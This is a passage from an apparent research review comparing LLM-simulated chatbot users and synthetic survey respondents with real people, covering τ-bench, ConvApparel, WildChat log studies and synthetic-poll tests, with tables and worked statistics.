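The success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the chatbot on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The chatbot succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake a difference of up to nine points for an improvement in the chatbot. The newer models may have seen τ-bench tasks in their training text, which could account for some of the difference.

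The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen the 18 by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both chatbot and customer, then picking three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs.

By design, the chatbot's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%. Some differences were larger when tasks were grouped by how often the chatbot had completed them with the simulator, and they went in both directions. On tasks it had never completed with the simulator, the chatbot succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap across the six groups, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

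Some of that gap would appear even if the simulator were perfect. If a chatbot has a one-in-five chance of completing a task, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will be classed as "impossible" even though some people will succeed at it. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look too easy. It explains the shortfall on the medium-difficulty tasks less readily, but each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

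The comparison between groups of people is more reliable, because they all did tasks from the same set. The chatbot succeeded with 50.6% of the white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group was only 22 people. The average gap between simulated and human success was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the African American Vernacular English speakers. Success rates among young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Testing a chatbot with only one polite simulated customer can miss that it serves some people much worse than others.

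Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. But their messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words, while the averages for different groups of people ranged from 11.2 to 14.8.

The study included a manual review of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The chatbot alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. The human customers misunderstood things, left parts out or followed the instructions only partly.

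This complicates the idea that simulated users are an easy mode for chatbots. Real customers do forget things and explain themselves badly, and a chatbot ought to cope with that. But participants in an experiment can also fail by misreading a description of somebody else's wishes, which real customers can't do. A customer who wants a thermostat that works with Google Home knows it, while a participant who has just read this in a paragraph of conditions may forget. Some of the chatbot's lower success with people may come from the experiment itself, and neither τ-bench study shows how much.

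### Tasks with more room to talk

A τ-bench customer has a narrow goal and a fixed set of facts. Simulators seem to differ more from people when the task leaves more for the user to decide. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, asked people to plan a trip, plan a meal, choose a present or work out how to learn a skill with the help of an AI assistant. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users based on OpenAI's GPT models. Each simulated user had a persona with details such as age, job, hobbies and spending habits, and the human participants described themselves under the same headings.

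The researchers compared the conversations on ten dimensions covering how users went about the task, how they talked and how they judged the result. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and human checkers agreed with at least 89% of its decisions on every dimension. The table gives some of the results.

| Behaviour | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a message, in tokens | 178 | 37 |
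| Messages per conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Conversations in which the user is polite | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Conversations with no feedback at all | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Conversations in which the user promises to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |

The simulated users wrote nearly five times as much per message as people did, and almost always thanked the assistant and promised to follow its suggestions. Most people just asked their next question or left. People were also more likely to work towards a plan step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for the whole plan at once, which again gives the assistant a fuller request than it would normally get.

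Simulated users also rated the assistant more highly than people did. They gave it full marks for detail in 99.7% of their conversations, while human users did so in 68.3% of theirs. Outside readers gave full marks in 88.9% of the simulated users' conversations. Because the outside readers and simulated users rated the same conversations, the difference between their ratings can only come from who was judging.

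People and simulated users both usually began with a broad plan and then refined parts of it, though simulated users often skipped the refinement when choosing presents. People's questions were generally a little more specific, except when the task was learning a skill, where simulated users asked the more specific questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to ask precise questions about a skill they know nothing about. If so, this is a small case of excess knowledge, in which the model can ask about the details of a programming language because it already knows the language.

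The conditions were similar but not identical. People talked to randomly chosen assistants, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, while the simulated users always talked to GPT models. People also worked on 79 tasks and the simulated users on 22. Wang and colleagues checked the effect of the assistant by comparing people who had a GPT model with those who had another. Some behaviours varied, but not enough to change the overall pattern. For example, no feedback was the most common outcome in both groups, at 76.5% and 68.6%. These differences in set-up are very unlikely to explain gaps as large as 99.8% against 4.7%, though they might explain smaller ones, such as the gap in the number of messages.

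### A shop assistant built to annoy

In *ConvApparel*, a Google study, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built two shopping assistants because patience is hard to measure when the chatbot works well. The good assistant was helpful and had a proper search system. The bad one was instructed to misread the customer slightly, ask about irrelevant things and drop in "fun facts", and its search results were worse. The researchers sent about 80% of the conversations to the good assistant. The 897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations about finding clothes or shoes, then reviewed each exchange and noted how they had felt. They reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06 on the study's scale), and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38).

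The team then tested three simulated shoppers, all using Google's Gemini models:

- **A prompted simulator** received much the same instructions as the participants, and a reminder that real users are usually brief. The prompt also said it could leave if it became annoyed.
- **An example-based simulator** also received, before each message, the three human conversations most similar to its own.
- **A fine-tuned simulator** was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that the team had trained further on the human conversations.

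In the main test, the example-based and fine-tuned simulators learned only from conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one. Real shoppers had become more frustrated with the bad assistant and less willing to accept its recommendations, and a good simulator should do the same without examples of those conversations. In Google's summary of the work, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted simulator largely failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient, even though its prompt allowed it to leave. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions.

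The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative percentages, to measure how far each simulator was from people. For instance, if 90% of human conversations have ended by the third turn and 10% of simulated ones have, the statistic is at least 0.8. Zero means the two distributions are the same, and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Shoppers compared with people | Length of conversation | Words written |
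|---|---|---|
| Prompted, bad assistant | 0.872 | 0.755 |
| Example-based, bad assistant | 0.649 | 0.557 |
| Fine-tuned, bad assistant | 0.436 | 0.154 |
| A second group of people, good assistant | 0.033 | 0.045 |

Fine-tuning on real conversations made the simulated shoppers much more like people, especially in how much they wrote. But their conversations still differed in length from people's far more than two groups of people's conversations differed from each other.

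Meshi and colleagues trained a model to tell human from simulated conversations, and it was right 99% of the time on conversations it had not seen. On average, it gave the simulated ones a 0.4% chance of being human. A simple program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so most of the clues were in the vocabulary. A Gemini model that had not been trained for the task was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing, even with a long description of what to look for. A chatbot's opinion on whether simulated interviews look realistic may therefore be unreliable.

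Fine-tuning removed the most obvious signs that the conversations were artificial. A detector trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations detected 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's, but one trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations detected nearly all of them, so the remaining signs were subtler but still consistent.

The evidence on frustration needs some caution, because a language model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were from what they wrote. On the human conversations, this judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports of frustration. Human readers did no better, at 0.12. Shoppers evidently leave much of their frustration out of what they write. The experiment shows whether a simulated shopper writes like a frustrated person, but it shows little beyond that.

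There is even less evidence on knowledge. Meshi and Goldman list encyclopaedic knowledge and patience among the faults of simulated users, but none of the behaviours the study counted measures knowledge directly. An experiment could test it by having the assistant state something false about a fabric and counting how many people and how many simulated shoppers object.

### Paid role-players as the yardstick

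In all four experiments, the "real" users were people whom researchers had asked to imagine a situation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a follow-up to ConvApparel, also paid participants to pretend to shop for themselves. Role-players are probably more patient than people who are really waiting for a refund or about to miss a flight, particularly when researchers have warned them that the system is an unfinished prototype, as in ConvApparel. The experiments may therefore understate the realism gap in politeness and patience, and may overstate it in success rates because of the misread instructions.

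Screening participants may have narrowed the gap further. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant had role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check against one author's judgement of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the author considered good. If it tended to reject blunt or erratic customers, the remaining participants would have seemed more polite and consistent than the full group.

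Counting words is a rough way to measure behaviour. "Sorry, that's the wrong booking" counts as polite whether the writer is apologetic or fed up. The scores for reaction to errors are especially rough, because the program counted frustration and changes of approach in every message, whether or not the chatbot had just made a mistake. But the broad finding on style does not depend on word lists alone. A separate model trained to recognise formal writing classed 70% of the messages from τ-bench's default simulator as formal, compared with 52% of people's messages.

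The experiments are also limited to shops, airlines, clothes and everyday planning. They do not cover medical advice, coding help or complaints about serious problems. The simulators date from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest.

A deeper problem is that role-players are given a goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that a person told to buy a flight never really decides not to, and that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when its goal is met. A simulator could therefore match role-players in every respect and still wrongly predict which real customers give up. ConvApparel partly avoids this problem because its shoppers followed their own tastes and could leave without choosing anything, but they were not spending their own money. To test whether simulated customers lose interest when real ones do, Chen used sales conversations in which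 the customers decided for themselves whether to pay.

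## Comparisons with records of real conversations

Chen's customers were deciding about their own money, so researchers did not have to assign them goals. Logs of ordinary chatbot use also record people pursuing their own goals, and they are far more plentiful. Researchers take a logged conversation, have a model write its own version of the user's part, and compare the result with the original. The model may write only the user's next message or, given a short description of what that person wanted, play the user for a whole conversation.

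Using records of real conversations avoids the paid role-play, but it also removes control over what each person wants. τ-bench specifies each customer's goal in written instructions, whereas a log contains only what the person typed. Someone who asks for a cover letter, gets one and leaves may have been satisfied or may have given up, and the log would look the same in both cases.

The three main studies all use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

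### Guessing the next message

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, gave language models a WildChat user's first message and the chatbot's answer, and had them write the user's next message or indicate that the user would not reply. The nine main models, which include Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Qwen2, are open models from around 2024, when a first version of the study came out. With 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations, they produced 828,000 simulated replies.

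Some simulated replies were very odd. One real user asked for the probability that ten randomly chosen adults would have high blood pressure, got an explanation, and asked a related question. A simulated user replied to the same explanation with "I feel a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience".

The researchers compared real and simulated replies on 21 measures. One was whether the user replied at all, and the rest covered words (such as length and spelling mistakes), syntax (such as the mix of nouns and verbs), meaning, and style (such as politeness and punctuation). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between real and simulated replies across conversations. If three people reply with 5, 10 and 40 words and the model writes 50, 100 and 400, the correlation is 1, although every simulated reply is ten times as long as the real one. The correlations therefore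 measure whether a simulator tracks the differences between users, and they can miss excess detail completely.

The table gives the average correlations for three models with the three best prompts. The last row gives the results for twelve of the researchers, who did the same task.

| Who wrote the reply | Words | Syntax | Meaning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
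| GPT-5-mini | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| People | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

All the correlations are low, including those for people, so a large part of the problem is that nobody can reliably guess what a stranger will type next. People were clearly better than the models only at syntax.

The researchers were better than the models at predicting when users would stop. In the logs, 62% of users left after the first answer, while the nine models carried on in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases. Ivey and colleagues scored these predictions with F1, which is twice the number of correctly predicted endings divided by the sum of predicted and actual endings. If 62 of 100 users leave, and a model ends 13 conversations and gets 8 of them right, its F1 is 16/75, or 0.21, which was about the best score of the nine models. Tossing a coin would score 0.55,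 and the researchers scored 0.60. The models ended conversations about equally often whether or not the real user had left.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model, which made little difference. The best prompt told the model to pretend to be a person using ChatGPT, to be brief and casual, and not to thank the chatbot. The worst prompt compared being human to acting in an intricate play and asked for a character from a novel set in the 1800s. On words, the weakest model scored 0.21 with the best prompt, while the strongest model scored 0.04 with the worst. No prompt solved the problem of when to end the conversation, and even prompts that explicitly allowed the model not to reply had an average F1 of 0.11. Giving the model more of the conversation did not help either, as it did no better at the eleventh message than at the third.

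### Users who are easy to imitate

Ivey and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 conversations each in English, Chinese and Russian, using three models and ten of the measures. The results were broadly similar, and the models failed to reproduce the endings of conversations in all three languages. The simulated Chinese users followed real differences in length and wording somewhat better, and the English ones did better on sentiment and rudeness. The researchers suggest that safety training may have a stronger effect in languages with less training text. Mixtral 8x7B, the smallest of the three models, often did worse than the others in Chinese and Russian.

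A larger test used 100,000 English conversations to find when simulation works best. Simulated replies were closest to real ones when the user already wrote like a chatbot, with a long, polite first message containing few spelling mistakes and little abuse. The models hardly changed their style to match other users, so they were worst at simulating curt, careless or rude people. This is a form of the variance compression also found in surveys.

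Simulation also worked worse for programming and better for stories, probably because a user who asks for a story often just asks for more of it. Together, all the features in the analysis, including subject and the user's region, explained only about 12% of the variation in similarity, so they are poor predictors of how closely a simulation will match any single conversation.

### Missing friction

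In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how much conversational friction simulated users reproduce. Conversational friction is anything a user does, or fails to do, that makes the chatbot's task harder, such as leaving out background, making mistakes, complaining or not saying whether an answer was useful.

The study used about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which a user spent at least four turns on one task. The tasks fell into 16 domains, including travel, finance, cybersecurity, mental health and poetry. GPT-4o-mini summarised each user's aim in under 20 words, and a simulated user then pursued the same aim with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot. The seven simulators were UserLM, the model trained to write like users, and two versions each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3. One version played "a human user" and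 the other played a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

The researchers compared eight dimensions:

- **What users do:** their intent (for example, looking up a fact or asking for a text) and the feedback they give.
- **What users reveal:** their emotions, details of their identity, and their knowledge.
- **How users write:** length, readability and vocabulary, and errors.

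The comparisons of intent, feedback, emotion and identity used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose real users give no feedback in 80% of messages, praise in 10% and criticism in 10%, while simulated users give none in 50%, praise in 45% and criticism in 5%. The differences are 30, 35 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 35 points. This means 35% of the simulated messages would need a different label to match the real mix.

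| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Feedback distance | Identity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a task persona | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The simulated users praised the chatbot more than real users did, expressed joy more often, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. They did this even though the prompts for the GPT and Gemma models said that people make typos, find typing an effort and don't say everything at the start. GPT-5.2 made about as many errors as people, but with a task persona it wrote 14 times as many words, so errors seem easier to imitate than brevity.

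The task personas made the identity distance much larger for all three models. A plausible reason is that a model told it is a newly diagnosed diabetic keeps mentioning the diagnosis, while real users with diabetes often just ask their question.

Real users mostly wanted facts or finished text, while simulated users more often asked for analysis or advice on methods. In job applications, for example, people asked the chatbot to write or edit a CV, while GPT-4o-mini, simulating these users, tended to ask how to improve one. Testing a chatbot on the simulated requests would therefore give too much weight to advice and analysis.

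To compare knowledge, the researchers had a model list what each real and simulated user seemed to know and not know, then measured how similar the lists were in meaning. The lists matched better for job applications and brand names than for general health and political discussion. One real user who wanted a diagnosis for a patient gave the patient's blood pressure, pulse, temperature and symptoms, and used the abbreviation for a blood-gas test. In the same scenario, UserLM made up a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. The simulated user knew less than the real one rather than more, partly because of the method: the short summary UserLM was given left out the details that the real user had.

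Simulators also failed to match how real users' behaviour changes between domains. Real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when looking for brand names, but UserLM did not reproduce this difference. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 used the plain persona, the correlation between their conversation lengths in words and those of real users across domains was near zero.

UserLM came closest to real users overall, but it had an advantage. It was trained on WildChat, and the researchers discarded any of its messages longer than 25 words, as its developers advised. The labels for feedback and identity also came from a language model. When the researchers checked these labels by hand, the common ones were reasonably accurate, but there were too few examples to judge rare ones such as explicit criticism, which is among the most important kinds of friction.

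### Measuring the distance between two crowds

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of real and simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals, with Qwen3.5-122B as the chatbot.

The method has three steps. First, a language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings, including how they make requests, what background they give and how they write. It leaves out the subject matter. Second, a program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Third, the researchers compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

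KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) is the simulated share. Suppose real users are split evenly between two clusters, terse and chatty, while a simulator is terse 1% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is 0.5 × log(50) + 0.5 × log(0.505), or about 1.61. Swapping P and Q gives 0.64. The first figure is larger when a simulator misses something common, and the second is larger when it often produces something that is rare in real conversations. Jensen–Shannon divergence accounts for both errors by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap, and is 0.19 in this example.

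| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained to imitate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were much further from real users than two groups of real users were from each other. Most missed real users' behaviour about as much as they invented behaviour. They were closest to real users on requests and background, and much further from them on style. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the divergence was 0.126 for requests and 0.550 for style. Many simulators resembled each other, so testing a chatbot with several of them may add little variety. Mixing two with different habits did bring the simulated users slightly closer to real ones.

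Mehri and colleagues identified the behaviours involved by looking for words that were common in the descriptions of one group of clusters and rare in the others. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject solutions and report errors. It missed terse, businesslike users who simply give orders, and it invented users who are constantly positive and grateful and who say hello and goodbye. The list of missed behaviour also includes fragments such as "did respond" and "evaluation occurred". These probably come from descriptions of users who did *not* respond, because the program removed common words such as "not". If so, the simulator had the same trouble with early departures that Ivey and colleagues found.

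Fifteen people tested the clusters by picking the odd one out from three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and were right 86.7% of the time. The ranking of the simulators hardly changed with the number of clusters. The size of the gap is less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.059 when the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. They argue that raw text mostly reflects the subject, which the simulated conversations share with the real ones by design. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on a model's description of behaviour. Some of the gap may also come from the chatbot, because the real users were talking to older models than the simulated users were.

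The studies disagree about whether assistant tuning makes models' writing less like people's. Mehri and colleagues found that the untuned Qwen3.5 4B was closer to real users on writing than the tuned version (0.557 against 0.609, where lower is closer). Ivey and colleagues found that the untuned versions of three models wrote replies no closer to people's than the tuned versions did, and often less close. But they prompted the models with instructions, which untuned models follow poorly. Neither test outweighs the survey evidence that tuning narrows the range of answers.

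### Where logs and experiments differ

In both designs, simulated users are too polite, too pleased and too forthcoming, and style is harder to imitate than the content of a request. The agreement is valuable because the designs have different weaknesses. Paid role-players may be unusually patient, but people who wrote to a chatbot for their own reasons were also much less effusive than the simulations of them. In *TRACER* (2026), too much information at once was given as a reason for judging Gemini and Doubao simulators non-human in 78% to 87% of cases.

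Message length differs less consistently between real and simulated users. The real users in Liu and colleagues' study wrote about 21 words per message, far fewer than most of the simulated ones. But *Controllable User Simulation* reports an average of 113 words per message for real WildChat users, against 75 for a simulator given a persona and a goal. The simulator sent more messages per conversation, 7.9 against 4.3. The real users' average is probably higher because some of them paste in whole documents or programs, which simulated users do not have, so message length is not a reliable measure of excess detail.

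Models also rank differently depending on the study design. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best of the 24 simulators on WildChat but well behind GPT-5.1 in Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench experiment. UserLM did well on the logs, which resemble its training data, but did not close the gap with customers on τ-bench. A developer choosing a simulator should therefore test it on the kind of conversation it will have to imitate. None of the three main log studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.4, so they provide no direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

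Using a language model to judge realism would be cheaper, but it can favour overly detailed and idealised answers. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users 0.851 for quality and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated users were more cooperative and wordier. The reference dialogues were shorter and often read like test items, so they were an imperfect standard.

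When a simulator plays a whole logged conversation, the description of the user's goal is written by a model that has read the conversation to the end, so it can include things the person only worked out along the way. The simulated user then starts with a clearer aim than the real one had, which could make it look more coherent for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Role-players in τ-bench also start with a clear aim, so neither design captures people who begin without knowing what they want. Researchers could study such people by asking volunteers to write down their aim before starting a task of their own, then giving the simulator only that note.

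Neither design shows what a user knew or felt but didn't type, unless researchers asked, as they did in ConvApparel. These log studies also haven't tested whether a chatbot trained with a more realistic simulator serves people better. Logs contain little information about who the users were. WildChat gives a user's rough location but, unlike surveys, not their age, job or politics, so researchers can't use it to check whether a simulated 52-year-old bus driver behaves like real ones.

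## Tests against population surveys

Surveys record who the respondents are, and the best kind for testing simulated answers is a probability survey. Its organisers draw people at random from the whole population instead of letting them sign up. The results still contain chance error, and some of the people drawn refuse to answer, but no better record exists of what a whole country thinks.

Researchers put a survey's questions to a synthetic sample modelled on its participants and compare the two sets of answers. The simplest comparison is between overall percentages, but a synthetic sample can do well on this and badly on all the others. The other comparisons include the percentages within groups such as women or Republicans, how much the answers vary, how answers to different questions are related (for example, whether people who trust banks also trust the courts) and how many respondents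 say "don't know".

### Pew's test of digital twins

In a Pew Research Center report published in September, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) had AI models answer as digital twins and compared the results with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also describes how the synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

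The researchers also examined how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Another chapter covers questions on current events, which a model may have learned little about in training. In a review of earlier studies, Pew Research Center added that AI estimates understate how much the public disagrees. Pew had already ruled out simulated respondents for its own polls, so it had a stake in the results, but academic researchers have found similar faults.

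A model's tendency to give the typical answer could produce both near-universal answers and exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose equal numbers of men and women say whether they support two new local taxes, and a model always picks the most likely answer for each sex.

| Share in favour | Tax A, people | Tax A, synthetic | Tax B, people | Tax B, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
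| Men | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 65% | 100% |

On tax A, the gap between men and women grows from 20 points to 100, even though the overall percentage is exactly right. On tax B, the gap disappears and a two-thirds majority becomes unanimous. Real models are less extreme, but the example shows why a correct overall percentage is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, and how the same tendency can exaggerate some group differences and erase others. A model that gave each group's average, as in the earlier variance calculation, would preserve the gaps between groups.

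### Overall percentages and missing "don't know" answers

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, tested OpenAI's models against its own online poll of 1,500 American adults from June 2025. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, turned each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, home state, ideology and party into a persona, then asked the models three of the poll's questions. The average error per answer option ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, while a second random sample of 1,500 people would typically differ from the first by one or two points. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5 and had the lowest error of all the models tested.

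With GPT-4o-mini, 39% of simulated respondents approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 42% of real ones. The figures are fairly close, but the model was given each persona's party, which predicts approval of a president very well. Another question was whether to limit cities' power to restrict dense housing, part of a set of proposals called the Abundance Agenda. The debate was newer than the model's training data, and opinion on it did not divide neatly by party.

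| Answer | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% |

The synthetic sample got the winning side wrong. Even without the people who didn't know, the real respondents preferred to keep the rules by 61% to 39%. A politician who saw only the synthetic results would think that a clear majority wanted the change, when fewer than three in ten people did and about as many had no opinion.

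People often first hear of a policy in the survey itself, and "don't know" is then their honest answer. A model can produce an opinion on zoning as easily as one on the president. Morris's prompt probably made the shortage of "don't know" answers look worse than it is, because it told the model to return the most likely answer for the persona. "Don't know" can be common without being the most common answer in any group, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly might never give it. A fairer test would ask the model to choose an answer at random, in proportion to how often such people give it. The instruction does less to explain why the model favoured the housing reform.

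Surveys can be wrong, so an election is a useful outside check. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. This measure, the square root of the average squared miss, gives large misses extra weight. Fourteen races are too few to conclude much from a 1.9-point difference. Elections are also relatively easy to simulate, for the same reason as presidential approval. The result is therefore better evidence that synthetic polls failed to improve on real ones than that they are generally almost as good.

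### Differences between groups

Errors tend to be larger for subgroups than for the whole population, which matters because people often commission surveys to learn how groups differ. In Morris's test, the average error for racial and age groups was 8 points. GPT-4o-mini's answers put disapproval of Trump among Black Americans at 85%, when the real figure was 70%.

Researchers had seen the same thing with older models. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with feeling thermometers, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. They gave the model the traits of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it play each person 30 times. It produced about 3.6 million ratings of parties, racial and religious groups, liberals, conservatives and others.

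All the model's average ratings were within one standard deviation of the human averages, a generous standard since one standard deviation was about 20 points. The model also put the groups in roughly the right order. The results were worse within parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans, especially Black Republicans, were also too extreme. The errors were often 10 to 20 points and made American politics look more hostile than it was.

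*When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026, tested how such errors could affect a business decision. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 100 simulated respondents per question. For each question, they looked for the group most likely to give a high answer, as a marketing team would when choosing whom to target.

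When Sonnet 4.6 answered as individuals, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. It ranked the wrong group highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, its gap was at least 25 points when the real one was 10 or less.

Some of this inflation comes from sample size. The human figures come from thousands of people per question, while the simulated ones come from about 100. If half of every group would say yes, and 100 respondents fall into seven groups of about 14, the highest and lowest groups will typically differ by around 36 points by chance. The measured gaps, wrong targets and false divisions would therefore all be too high even for a perfect simulator. A fairer comparison would draw equally small samples of real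 people and compute the same figures.

Chance cannot explain the largest errors, though. Real people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while Sonnet 4.6's simulated respondents differed by 74 points. Over-determination was also extreme for Americans' confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation but up to 67% of the simulated variation.

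Other studies have found gaps between groups that are too small. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and ethnicity on some questions, but erased differences in access to services and other aspects of lived experience. Across all the questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

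The tax example suggests how differences in access to services could disappear. If most people in every group can see a doctor when they need one, the most likely answer is the same for every group, and the people who can't, whom a health department would most want to hear about, are missing from the results. Ratto's study does not test this explanation, and its findings on which differences survive differ from those of *Necessary for What?* (2026), which found that models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. A researcher therefore can't assume that simulated gaps are always too wide and shrink them all by the same amount.

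### Comparison with simple guesses

A model's accuracy in predicting people's answers, such as 59%, means little without a simple method to compare it with. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used a demographic lookup table for this comparison. The researchers split the real participants into two halves and recorded the most common answer for each combination of traits in the first half. They then used the table to predict the answers of each person in the second half. If there were too few matches for someone's exact combination, the table used the most common answer in a broader group or, failing that, the most common answer overall.

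| Method | General Social Survey, answers right | World Values Survey, answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

No model was more accurate than the table. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better than the table on the American survey, at 62.2%. Many of the international questions have ten answer options, which makes an exact match difficult, but the models still did worse than the table when the researchers gave credit for near misses. Sonnet 4.6, the more capable of the two Claude models, was no more accurate than Haiku 4.5 on the American questions.

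The lookup table has an advantage because the researchers built it from answers to the same questions they were testing. A company with a new product has no such answers, and would have less need for a simulation if it did. The result shows that these models add nothing to a survey that already exists. They could still be useful when no survey exists, though the result makes their guesses about individuals look poor.

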